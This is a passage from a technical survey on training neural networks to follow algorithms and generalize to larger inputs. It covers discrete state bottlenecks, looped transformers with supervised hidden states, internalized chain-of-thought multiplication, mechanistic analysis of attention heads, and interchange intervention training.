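Hint-ReLIC still lets the network carry any information from one step to the next. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) restrict this by making the processor assign each node and link one of a fixed set of states after every step. These states correspond to the algorithm's own. This restriction is a discrete bottleneck, and *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* uses one in a transformer.

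Each node also receives a message from only one neighbour, because ordinary attention would spread over more and more neighbours as the graph grew. Numbers such as distances stay outside the states, since rounding them to a few symbols would lose information. They can influence which neighbour's message a node receives, and the network can select operations that keep, move, add or increment them without having to learn arithmetic.

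Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained these networks with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 1,600. The six tasks included finding shortest paths and searching a graph, but not sorting. The networks scored 100% on every task at every size. On the shortest-path task at 1,600 nodes, one of the ordinary networks used for comparison found the right predecessor for 84.5% of nodes but got no whole graph right. Without the discrete states, the new design did no better than the ordinary networks.

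The networks were trained with full teacher forcing, which had hurt Ibarz and colleagues' sorting models. Teacher forcing is much less risky here because the states are discrete, so a correct state is identical to the one seen in training. An ordinary network's vectors can be slightly off after each step and drift away from anything the network has seen.

The small number of states also makes it possible to prove that a trained network is correct. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and the message depends only on the states of the sender and the link. With $S$ node states and $M$ possible messages, there are $S \times M$ combinations to check, and the links can be checked the same way. A larger graph can't produce a transition outside this set, so a network that gets every transition right is also correct on larger graphs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova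 checked their trained networks this way.

Besides those transitions, the proof depends on the network choosing the right neighbour to take information from. This was confirmed by checking that a link with the best number, such as the shortest distance, always gets more attention than an otherwise identical link. The proof also assumes that the built-in comparisons and additions of numbers are exact. The number of steps came from running the original algorithm, so the proof doesn't show that a network would stop at the right time. It covers only networks that have passed the check, since training might fail to find the right transitions.

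Most importantly for tasks that people don't understand, someone must know the right transition in every case. People could still list what the network does in each state of such a task, but they wouldn't know the right transitions to compare the list with.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried training without hints on breadth-first search, which explores a graph in layers of increasing distance from a starting node. No network got a perfect score even on the validation problems. The best ones mostly used their states to label the layers. A network with $k$ states could label about $k$ layers and failed on nodes further away. Discrete states alone therefore don't prevent shortcuts. The correct method needs only two node states and two link states, too few to label many layers, so a tighter limit would rule out this shortcut. But to set the limit that low, people would need some idea of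 how simple the correct method is.

### The signal that ends a round

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort. They linked each place in the list only to its immediate neighbours, so a number can move at most one place per step and the network can't sort in a single parallel pass. Each place has one of six states, which record whether it is currently $i$, $j$, $k$, both $j$ and $k$, next in line to become $j$, or none of these. Every link has a bit giving the result of the comparison, so the network doesn't have to learn to compare numbers. It learns when to swap two numbers and how the states change.

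The state of one place can depend on something that happens far away. At step 5 of the example, the comparison of 2 and 3 at the start of the list ends the round, and the last place must then become $j$. Its only neighbour is the fourth place, which isn't involved in the comparison. Mylonas and Spyropoulos therefore added an extra node that gathers information from all the links and sends a summary to every place. They also trained this node directly to tell whether the round was ending. The loss at each step is

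$$L^{(t)} = L_{\text{state}}^{(t)} + L_{\text{scalar}}^{(t)} + \lambda_v L_v^{(t)}$$

where the terms score the states, the numbers at each place and the signal that ends the round, and $\lambda_v$ is 1.

The network trained only on lists of 16 numbers but correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128. It extrapolated to many more steps as well as to longer lists, since sorting a random list of 128 numbers takes about 4,200 comparisons on average, and a list of 16 takes fewer than 80.

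Without the term for the signal, the network sorted 0% of lists at every length, including 16. It was still trained on the correct states and numbers at every step, and the extra node had access to the comparison that ends the round, but the network did not learn to use that information. This may be because a round ends in only about one step in five. A network that always predicted that the round would continue would get most of the states right, and teacher forcing would correct its mistakes before the next step. When the network runs without teacher forcing, a single missed ending makes the sort fail. Mylonas and Spyropoulos did not test this explanation.

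The researchers could solve the problem because they knew exactly what information insertion sort requires at that step. If they had understood the method less well, they could have seen from the 0% score that something was missing, but not what to supervise. The result also doesn't show that the signal would be enough on its own, because both versions included the chain, the comparison bits and the predefined states.

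The successful network followed insertion sort on longer lists. Its states matched the algorithm's at every step on lists of 64 and 128 numbers while it ran on its own predictions. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the states and the numbers are all that the network carries from one step to the next. However, the case-by-case proof that covers graph networks on graphs of any size doesn't directly apply here, because the extra node mixes information from all the links in varying proportions. In their 2023 study, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also looked inside networks on lists of 64 numbers. They measured when the pointers settle and how closely the internal vectors match for two lists whose numbers are in the same relative order, but neither measurement identifies the method a network uses. Veličković, Mahdavi, Ibarz, Bevilacqua and their colleagues relied mainly on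 final scores.

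## Supervising hidden states in arithmetic on graphs

Mylonas and Spyropoulos built their network's discrete states around a single sorting algorithm. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (October 2025), Awni Altabaa, Siyu Chen, John Lafferty and Zhuoran Yang at Yale supervised the hidden states of a looped transformer on a task closer to school mathematics, in which each result depends on earlier ones. They also examined how one of their networks worked on problems four times larger than those in training.

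### Solving a graph layer by layer

Each problem is a list of equations. Some give a variable its number directly, and the others define a variable by adding, subtracting or multiplying earlier ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every value is a remainder between 0 and 22. The variables and their dependencies form a graph. The paper's example has nine variables:

| Depth | Equations and values |
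|---|---|
| 1 | $x_7 = 20$; $x_{42} = 2$; $x_{88} = 6$; $x_{115} = 14$ |
| 2 | $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42} = 22$; $x_{91} = x_{42} + x_{88} = 8$; $x_{55} = x_{88} \times x_{115} = 84 \to 15$ |
| 3 | $x_{101} = x_{23} \times x_{91} = 176 \to 15$; $x_{30} = x_{91} - x_{88} + x_{55} = 17$ |

A variable has depth 1 if the problem gives its value. Otherwise its depth is one more than that of the deepest variable it depends on. The method that Altabaa and colleagues wanted the network to learn works through one depth per pass. The first pass reads the four given numbers, the second works out $x_{23}$, $x_{91}$ and $x_{55}$ from them, and the third works out the last two. After the first pass, every pass does the same two things: it looks up values and combines them. (Equations with several operations run from left to right, so 2 + 10 × 14 means 12 × 14.)

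A graph counts as solved only if the network finds every value correctly. Training graphs had at most 32 variables and test graphs had up to 128, so the task tests length generalization.

### The alignment loss

The pathway objective, which the paper calls the algorithm alignment loss, is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{Depth}(x_i) \le t\} \; \ell\left(W_{\text{value}} E_i^{(t)}, \text{Value}(x_i)\right)$$

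Here $T$ is the number of passes, $i$ runs over the $n$ symbols in the input, and $E_i^{(t)}$ is the hidden state at symbol $i$ after pass $t$. The same matrix $W_{\text{value}}$ turns that state into a score for each possible value after every pass. $\text{Value}(x_i)$ is the correct value, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct value a high probability. $\mathbf{1}\{\text{Depth}(x_i) \le t\}$ equals 1 if the variable's depth is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise.

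In the example, the loss does not penalize a wrong value for $x_{23}$ after the first pass, but does after the second and third. The loss therefore includes a value only once the intended method could have produced it, which removes the reward for early guessing found in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*.

The loss trains the network to compute each value by a given pass but doesn't penalize computing it earlier, even if the network works out $x_{101}$ on the second pass. The smaller networks probably can't do this, because their repeated block has only two layers, which leaves little room for more than one round of looking up and combining.

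By the last pass, the loss covers every variable, so the same readout gives both the intermediate values and the answers, whereas the CLRS networks use separate decoders for the two.

### Recurrence, rounding and repair

The alignment loss is one of four components. Another is recurrence, with the number of passes proportional to the graph's depth. Recurrence alone doesn't determine what each step computes. Liang and colleagues studied models trained on answers, and some succeeded without tracking every intermediate value.

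The third component is a discrete bottleneck. After each pass, the network converts the hidden state at each symbol into four labels: the kind of symbol, the variable, the operation and the value. It keeps only the highest-scoring option for each label and builds the input to the next pass from those labels. For example, the second pass changes the labels for $x_{23}$ from "variable, $x_{23}$, no operation, empty" to "variable, $x_{23}$, no operation, 22". As in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks, this rounding removes small errors before the next pass. It also allows teacher forcing, which Altabaa and colleagues say makes training more efficient.

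Rounding can't help once the network has chosen the wrong label, because 21 is as valid a state as 22. The fourth component therefore trains the network with corrupted states. At each pass, with a small probability, the training program replaces some of the stored values with other values, and the network has to correct them to achieve a low loss.

Suppose the value of $x_{23}$ changes from 22 to 5 after the second pass. Multiplying by the wrong value gives $x_{101} = 5 \times 8 = 40 \to 17$ instead of 15. To get 15 on the third pass, the network has to recalculate $x_{23}$ from $x_7$ and $x_{42}$ and then multiply. Looking up and combining values twice in one pass should take a deeper block. Altabaa and colleagues found that error correction gave no significant improvement with two layers in the block but worked with four.

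### From 32 variables to 128

Altabaa and colleagues compared networks with different combinations of these components, along with transformers trained on final values or on written working.

| Training | Graphs solved completely |
|---|---|
| Final values only, with or without recurrence | Few beyond small sizes, even within the training range |
| Written working (chain of thought) | Nearly all up to 32 variables and most up to about 40, followed by a rapid decline |
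| Scaled recurrence and supervised hidden states | More than with written working, but with a slow decline as graphs grow |
| The same, with a discrete bottleneck | Significantly more on large graphs |
| The same, with corrupted states | Nearly all, at every size up to 128 |

The written working repeated each equation, filled in the values and gave the result, as in $x_{101} = x_{23} \times x_{91} = 22 \times 8 = 15$. Some models copied the equations correctly but still got values wrong. Altabaa and colleagues suspect arithmetic errors, but the models may instead have looked up the wrong values, and checking the copied equations can't distinguish the two.

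The networks with continuous states got gradually worse as graphs grew larger, even though they had the right targets at every pass and enough passes to finish. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to noise that builds up in the hidden states from one pass to the next. The improvement from rounding supports that explanation.

The comparison doesn't show how much the alignment loss contributes by itself. The recurrent networks trained on final values always ran for a fixed number of passes, so the first supervised version differs from them in that respect as well as in its loss. The comparison also leaves out models with a discrete bottleneck but no supervision, and models with error correction but no bottleneck.

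A graph with four times as many variables also isn't necessarily four times as deep. Altabaa and colleagues plot accuracy for up to 18 passes, whereas the maze networks ran for hundreds or thousands. Their experiment therefore tests whether the network can find the right value in a long input much more than whether it can keep a long calculation going.

### What people had to supply

Most of the human knowledge went into training. Someone had to decide that the method should work one depth at a time, then write a program to calculate the depth and correct value of every variable, which is easy for arithmetic.

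Designing the four labels also required knowledge of the method. The labels let the network store one number for each variable, but no other intermediate results, between passes. This is enough because later equations need only each variable's value. If the designers had left out something the method needs, the network could not have carried it forward, however good the rest of the training was.

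On a new graph, the network needs only the equations and the number of passes. A program can work out that number from the equations without solving them, so it is easy to supply here, but it would be hard to supply in a task where people can't tell beforehand how many steps a solution takes.

Altabaa and colleagues also used correct answers to the hard problems, since for each method they reported the settings with the best average score on test graphs of 8 to 128 variables. The choice of positional encoding was critical, and a relative encoding did best by far in the networks with discrete states. Developers who couldn't check answers on large graphs would have to choose the encoding another way, and several encodings may look equally good on small graphs.

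Later work reduces some of these requirements. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, added a repeated block to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, and trained it to follow objects as they move between five boxes. (This is not the group that studied grokking.) After pass $k$, the model has to predict the arrangement after the first $k$ moves:

$$L = \sum_k \text{CE}\left(Q(s_k), z_{\min(k, d)}\right)$$

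where $s_k$ is the hidden state, $Q$ the layers that read an answer from it, $z_k$ the correct answer after $k$ moves, $d$ the total number of moves and CE the cross-entropy. After training on sequences of at most 32 swaps, the model got all five boxes right on 95.5% of sequences of 512 swaps, averaged over six training runs. A version that wrote out its working scored 0.8%, which is the level of chance.

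Wang and colleagues rescaled each hidden state after every pass to the size it had after the first one, instead of using a discrete bottleneck. On a related version of the task, models with this rescaling remained accurate at 16 times the training length, the longest tested. Models with the same intermediate targets but no rescaling failed at about twice the training length. Correct targets alone don't keep a repeated computation stable, which agrees with the slow decline of the continuous networks on graphs. Rescaling is a much weaker constraint than rounding, and results varied a lot between runs. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best of three runs scored 100% at 16 times the training length, but the average was 80.7%.

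The same method can also work without a supplied number of passes. Wang and colleagues trained the model to output after each pass whether it had finished, and it then did almost as well on 512 swaps as when they gave it the exact number of passes (92.9% against 93.2%). Stopping at the right time matters in these models because running a few extra passes destroys the answer.

They also found a way to do without intermediate labels. The first $k$ moves of a long sequence form a complete shorter problem, so a copy of the model can solve it, and its answer becomes the target for pass $k$. People supplied only the final answers. With some extra training on stretched positions, a model trained on up to 16 moves correctly named the contents of a box 85% of the time after 256 moves, compared with 20% by chance.

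This needs less knowledge than writing out every state, but people still have to know that the first part of the problem is itself a problem of the same kind, and that its answer is a step towards the final answer. That holds for a list of moves, and it should hold for a graph whose equations come in order. It fails for the shortest route through a maze, since the shortest route through half the maze may not be part of the shortest route through the whole maze.

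Ordinary word problems don't come with a program that calculates the intermediate states, so Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, took their training targets from written solutions. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer, ran the model over those positions several times, and trained the hidden states to predict the text of the reasoning steps. On GSM8K, the model came within one point of a version that wrote its steps out, and its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster.

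Supervising hidden states can work in a model of practical size, but this is weak evidence about easy-to-hard transfer. Fan and colleagues chose the number of blank positions to cover nearly all the solutions in their data, so a problem with many more steps would not fit. The loss also applies only after the last pass, so it specifies which steps the hidden states should contain but not the order in which the model computes them.

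### Inside a network on graphs of 128 variables

Altabaa and colleagues studied the internals of a simpler network than the one with the best results. Its block had two layers with 16 attention heads each, and it used the discrete bottleneck without error correction and learned only addition. They trained it on graphs of at most 32 variables and used graphs of 128 variables for the experiments on its internals. The network they studied was the best from several training runs and solved 99.98% of the larger test graphs.

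To each graph they added a test equation such as

$$x_{91} + x_{88} + x_{55} = x_{30}$$

and studied the position of $x_{30}$, where the network has to produce the sum. They first put different variables in the place of $x_{91}$, leaving the rest of the equation alone, and measured how much the output of each attention head changed:

$$\text{relative variance} = \frac{\text{tr}(\text{Cov}(o_h))}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|o_h\|^2\right]}$$

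where $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ at the position of $x_{30}$. The numerator is its total variance across the altered equations, and the denominator is its average squared size. In the first layer, the measure was high for heads 4 and 8 and low for the others. Two different heads responded to changes in the second variable, and another four to changes in the third.

The weights of these heads are fairly strong evidence that the heads respond to a variable's name rather than to something else stored with it. They amplify the part of the hidden state that holds the name by a factor of about 15 and the other parts by about 5. The first layer therefore copies the three names to the position of $x_{30}$.

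Next, Altabaa and colleagues kept the names the same and changed the earlier equations to vary one variable's value at a time. Three groups of heads in the second layer responded, one for each variable, and their weights mostly amplified values. These heads use the copied names to find where the network calculated each variable, then copy its value to $x_{30}$.

The network succeeds on long inputs largely because it finds a value by the variable's name, which doesn't depend on how many equations come in between. The labels in Zhou and colleagues' parity problems had a similar effect. The training graphs were small, but together they used all 128 names, so the larger graphs contained no unfamiliar names.

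The feedforward part of the second layer then adds the three values. Altabaa and colleagues recorded its activity for all $23^3 = 12{,}167$ combinations of values $x$, $y$ and $z$ and broke it down into waves of different frequencies. Towards the output, the waves that grew stronger had the same frequency $a$ for all three values. Such waves depend only on the sum, as in

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a (x + y + z)}{23} + \varphi\right)$$

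where $\varphi$ shifts the wave. If the sum increases by 23, the angle increases by $a$ full turns and the cosine stays the same. For the values 7, 15 and 3, the sum is 25, and every wave has the same height as it would for a sum of 2, which is the correct answer. Several waves together can distinguish all 23 possible answers. The network does the division by 23 without a separate step, and the method bears little resemblance to how a person would do it. The alignment loss asked only for the right value after each pass and left the network free to find its own way of adding.

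The network made 40 errors in about 23,000 test graphs. Altabaa and colleagues traced nine to the first layer, where the heads attended to the wrong place, and one to the second layer, where they copied the wrong value. The other 30 occurred in the final addition. In most of the attention failures, the heads put almost no attention on the right variable, so these were occasional failures rather than a gradual weakening of attention.

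These experiments give good evidence that the network used this mechanism on the hard problems, but they changed only the input, so they show what each group of heads responds to. Showing that replacing a group's output would change the answer as predicted would take an interchange intervention. Altabaa and colleagues also didn't repeat the measurements on graphs of 32 variables or fewer. The copying weights are the same for any graph, but the heads could attend to different positions on the smaller ones.

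The network with the best results may work differently from the simpler one. It also handles subtraction and multiplication, and waves that depend on the sum of three values aren't enough to give their product. Its four layers must detect and repair wrong values, which the simpler network never does. When Altabaa and colleagues ran the simpler network for more passes than a variable needed, the first-layer heads no longer attended to the right places, and the finished value apparently passed through unchanged. For the network that was nearly perfect on all three operations, they report only scores on the larger graphs.

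## Multiplication without written working

Altabaa and colleagues supervised their graph networks' hidden states directly. A method can also move from text into hidden states if a model first learns to write its working and then gradually has to do without it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, tried this on multiplication and called it stepwise internalization. (CoT is short for chain of thought, another name for written working.)

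### Deleting the working a few tokens at a time

For 13 × 24, the working is 52 + 260 and the answer is 312. Deng and colleagues write every number backwards, so that the units come first, and delete the working from its beginning:

```
Stage 0    3 1 × 4 2 = 2 5 + 0 6 2 = 2 1 3
Stage 1    3 1 × 4 2 =   5 + 0 6 2 = 2 1 3
Stage 2    3 1 × 4 2 =     + 0 6 2 = 2 1 3
...
Stage 5    3 1 × 4 2 =           2 = 2 1 3
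Stage 6    3 1 × 4 2 =             = 2 1 3
```

After the training program has removed the first $s$ of the $m$ tokens of working, the loss is

$$L_s = -\log P(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z$ the working and $y$ the answer. At the last stage only $-\log P(y \mid x)$ remains, which is the loss for ordinary training on answers. The two methods end with the same objective, so any difference in the result comes from the weights that the earlier stages left behind.

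Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, and trained a separate model for each size of problem.

| Digits | Written working | Answers only | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The working for a 9 × 9 problem takes 246 tokens, so the internalized model answers about 11 times as fast as the one that writes everything out. GPT-2 Small could not internalize all of the working for 11 × 11 problems, but when it wrote out only part of the working, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as when writing out all of it. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to predict the hidden states of another that had learned to write its working. It reached 97% accuracy on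 4 × 4 problems but only 10% on 5 × 5.

The training is fragile. Deng and colleagues normally deleted eight tokens of the working per pass through the data, and deleting 16 made training on 7 × 7 problems fail. Of two 9 × 9 runs that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other didn't. Deleting from the end of the working instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Internalization closed less of the gap between training on answers alone and using written working on the word problems in GSM8K than it did on multiplication. Mistral-7B scored 38% on GSM8K when trained on answers, 51% after internalization and 68% with written working.

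### Partial products and the running sum

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined what an internalized model computes. They trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer from scratch on 4 × 4 problems.

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. The product $a_i b_j$ belongs in column $i + j$. With $r_{k-1}$ as the carry from the previous column ($r_{-1} = 0$), the running sum, answer digit and new carry for column $k$ are

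$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

where the last brackets mean rounding down. For 13 × 24:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Because of carries, each digit of the answer depends on every product in its own column and in all the columns to its right. In a 4 × 4 problem, the digit in column 3 depends on 10 products and the digit in column 5 depends on 15. Bai and colleagues call these links long-range dependencies. The running sum condenses the products into a single number.

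### Storing pairs and retrieving them

The internalized model spreads this work over its two layers. In the first layer, an attention head attends mainly to two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about that pair in the hidden state at its position. In the second layer, when the model is about to produce an answer digit, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products. The links from an answer digit back to the input form a tree.

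The head outputs a weighted sum of the vectors for the two digits, not their product. This gives up to 100 different points for the 100 possible pairs, and later parts of the network can turn each point into a product. The model also encodes digits as combinations of waves, much as the graph network did for addition modulo 23. Six wave components accounted for a median of 99% of the variation in the final hidden states and 84% in the digit embeddings (the vectors that stand for digits at the input). The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same six components would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers.

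Linear probes and measurements of how much each input digit contributes to each output digit also indicated that the model had the long-range links. All of this evidence is less direct than swapping a stored pair between two problems and predicting the new answer.

The written working multiplies the whole first number by one digit at a time and keeps a running total. For 8331 × 5015, it goes from 41,655 to 124,965 by adding 83,310. The internalized model instead appears to gather pairs of digits for each column. If so, even on problems of the same size as those in training, the model had already replaced the method that people supervised.

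### Why training on answers gets stuck

Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer network on the same 80,800 problems with answers alone. Even after 60 passes through the data, it got about 1% of them right, and a 12-layer network did no better. Yet about 81% of individual digits were correct, so answers had one or two wrong digits out of eight on average.

The middle digits of the answer are the hard ones. The units digit needs only one product, and the leading digit depends mostly on the leading digits of the two factors. The network learned these outer digits but never found the links for the middle ones, where the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the weights improves the result. One likely reason is that the last digit of a sum is hard to predict until nearly all of its terms are known. If a head finds one more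 of the ten products for column 3, the network may get hardly any closer to the right digit, so training does little to reinforce that change.

This is difficult but not impossible. Deng and colleagues trained a pretrained GPT-2 on answers alone, with ten times as many examples, and it reached 29% on 4 × 4 problems. They also cite MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic of mixed lengths, which reached 95%.

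### Supervising the running sum

Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer network without any written working but with a target for the running sum. At the position for each answer digit, a linear readout had to recover $\hat{c}_k$ from the output of each of two second-layer heads:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2} \sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \left( w_h^\top o_{h,k} - \hat{c}_k \right)^2$$

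Here $o_{h,k}$ is the output of head $h$ at the position for digit $k$, $w_h$ are the readout's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts. This is a pathway objective whose target is one number per answer digit. Like the graph networks' value targets, it specifies what the network should have computed but not how.

Accuracy rose from about 1% to 99%. The network learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, then the inner columns, ending with column 5. The new term probably helps because it rewards partial progress. Each additional product brings the estimate of the running sum closer to its true value, even while the last digit is still unpredictable.

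The resulting network resembles the internalized one, with a similar tree of digit pairs in its first layer. But one of its second-layer heads also attends to all the digits needed for an answer digit at once, which suggests that a network can compute the same intermediate quantity in more than one way. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term is specific to multiplication.

### Longer numbers

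None of these multiplication experiments tested a model on longer numbers than it was trained on. Deng and colleagues trained their models only on numbers of exactly the length in the table, and Bai and colleagues used only 4 × 4 problems. The results therefore show only that a known intermediate quantity can shape a network's pathway within the training range. A fifth digit in each factor would create nine new digit pairs, and the training did not teach any head where to store them.

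Transformers can multiply numbers longer than those in their training data with other training methods. Hou and colleagues' scratchpads worked at twice the training length, and Cho, Cha and colleagues report success at roughly two to three times the training length in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2025).

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication doesn't inherently need links between distant digits, and that they arise because the digits are written in a line of text and the model has only a few layers to combine them. Wei instead put the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. At each step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass from one cell to the next. Each step depends only on neighbouring cells, and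 a network with 321 parameters learned it from grids for numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When run repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every pair tested at lengths of up to 4,096 bits, with 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths.

The grid contains every partial product before the network starts, which removes much of the work that Bai and colleagues' network had to learn. Wei's rule never puts a number larger than 3 in a cell, however long the factors are, so long multiplications consist largely of local patterns that already occur in short ones. Even so, transformers given the same grids and targets predicted single steps perfectly but failed when run repeatedly on larger grids.

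### What internalization does to the method

A simpler task suggests how internalized steps might fail outside the training range. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to keep a running total modulo $n$ over 15 to 25 inputs. Training on written totals worked well and training on answers failed. When the researchers gradually deleted the written totals, many models still got more than 95% of new sequences right.

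Tsilivis and colleagues then tested sequences of the same length whose inputs added up to unusual totals. Models that wrote out each step still did well, but internalized models were much less likely to, and their accuracy fell further as more of the working was removed. The researchers suggest that internalized models combine many inputs at once, and that the part of the network that takes the remainder doesn't learn to take it reliably. If $n$ is 3 and there are 25 random inputs of 0, 1 or 2, nearly all the totals lie between 13 and 37. A model that adds everything up and then recalls the remainder for that total would rarely have seen 48. Longer sequences would cause the same problem, though Tsilivis and colleagues did not test them.

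Other results support the view that the step-by-step method had been replaced. Some single-layer networks internalized the task, though one layer can't carry out many steps in succession. Wider networks also did better than deeper ones with roughly the same number of parameters. A looped transformer has more room to carry out the steps in order because it passes through its layers repeatedly. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which these passes replace much of the written chain. But the paper warns that next-token prediction doesn't supervise the hidden steps, so a model may have trouble learning them.

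Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can internalize parity exactly, for every input of a given length. The proof keeps the part of the network that tells odd from even frozen, much as Huang and colleagues' proof did with the part that applied each action. In the experiments, that part had to change during internalization, which Tsilivis and colleagues think is the main reason for the failures on unusual totals. They partly remedied this by training on a mixture of examples with full, shortened and no working. The resulting model could answer directly or write out its steps, and it handled unusual totals better when it wrote out the steps.

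Models that calculate without writing out their steps can sometimes solve longer problems than those they were trained on. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of one to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, with no written working. When the equations always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Replacing its internal activations with ones from altered problems indicated that it calculated the intermediate results one after another.

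When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in training, accuracy fell to about 40% even on five-step problems. The model had learned to chain the numbers together with their signs. This works for $b = a - 3$ but not for $b = 3 - a$, where the sign of everything in $a$ has to change. With equations in forward order, the model got 92% of five-step problems right if no equation subtracted a variable, 20% if one did and 4% if two did.

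That difference let them check the first model beyond its training range. On seven-step problems, its accuracy changed only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, so it was probably not chaining numbers there. This evidence comes from scores, but the comparison makes it more informative than overall accuracy. For multiplication, Bai and colleagues looked inside their models only on problems of the training size. Wei's network went far beyond the training size, but Wei reports only whether its final answers were right.

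## Training a network to match a causal model

Bai and colleagues trained a network so that a readout could recover the running sum from its internal state. A network can satisfy this kind of loss by storing the sum in one place while computing the answer from something else. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues released a stricter objective that scores the effects of an internal state, and they published it in 2022 as interchange intervention training. It uses interchange interventions, the swaps of internal state described earlier, which researchers also use to inspect finished language models.

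### Swapping a partial sum

People must supply a causal model, which is a program or set of equations that specifies the method's variables and how each depends on the others. For $(a + b) + c$, the model could compute one intermediate variable, $V = a + b$, and then add $c$. People must also choose an alignment, which pairs each variable with a part of the network, such as a block of 50 units in one layer.

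In this example, the base problem is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and the source is 6 + 1 + 5 = 12. On the source, $V$ is 7. Putting that 7 into the base problem gives 7 + 4 = 11. This is the counterfactual target, the answer the network should give when its aligned part holds the state copied from the source. The four networks below all answer ordinary problems correctly, but they respond differently to the swap.

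| What the aligned part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a + b$, and the network adds $c$ to it | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| $a + b$, but the network gets its answer another way | 9 |
| $a + b + c$ | 12 |
| $b + c$, and the network adds $a$ to it | 6 + 2 = 8 |

A readout would find $a + b$ in both of the first two networks, but only the first gives 11 after the swap.

Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, writes the total loss as the ordinary task loss plus a weighted intervention loss. With the pairs of problems written out, it is

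$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{x,\,x'} \ell\big(N(x;\, H \leftarrow x'),\; C(x;\, V \leftarrow x')\big)$$

where $x$ is the base problem and $x'$ the source. $N(x; H \leftarrow x')$ is the network's output on $x$ when its aligned part $H$ has the state it had on $x'$, and $C(x; V \leftarrow x')$ is the causal model's output after the matching swap. The function $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. When the answer after a swap is wrong, training adjusts the weights that produced the copied state on the source problem as well as those that used it on the base problem.

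In the tiny network for logical AND described earlier, a single training update on one failed swap made every swap give the predicted answer.

### What zero loss guarantees

If the intervention loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning matching swaps have the same effect in both. The pairs include each problem paired with itself, for which the swap changes nothing, so zero loss also means the network answers every ordinary problem correctly.

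The guarantee covers only the inputs that the loss sums over. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ run from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 problems and a million pairs of problems, few enough to check them all. A network could pass every check by looking up $a + b$ in a table of 100 entries, but the table would have no entry for 12 + 5. Most tasks have far too many pairs to check, so Geiger and colleagues sampled them. A low loss on a sample is only evidence of a match, even within the training range.

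Zero loss also leaves some of the network unconstrained. When a causal model has several variables, training swaps them one at a time, so the loss doesn't test what happens when two change together. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that parts outside the alignment can still affect the output, even when the aligned parts work correctly. For example, one such part might add $a$ to the total while another subtracts it. The two cancel on the training problems but might not on larger numbers. *InterpBench* therefore adds a "strictness" loss for the parts that ordinary interchange training doesn't constrain.

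### Familiar digits in new places

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The training set excluded every image with a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at bottom right. The test used the excluded placements.

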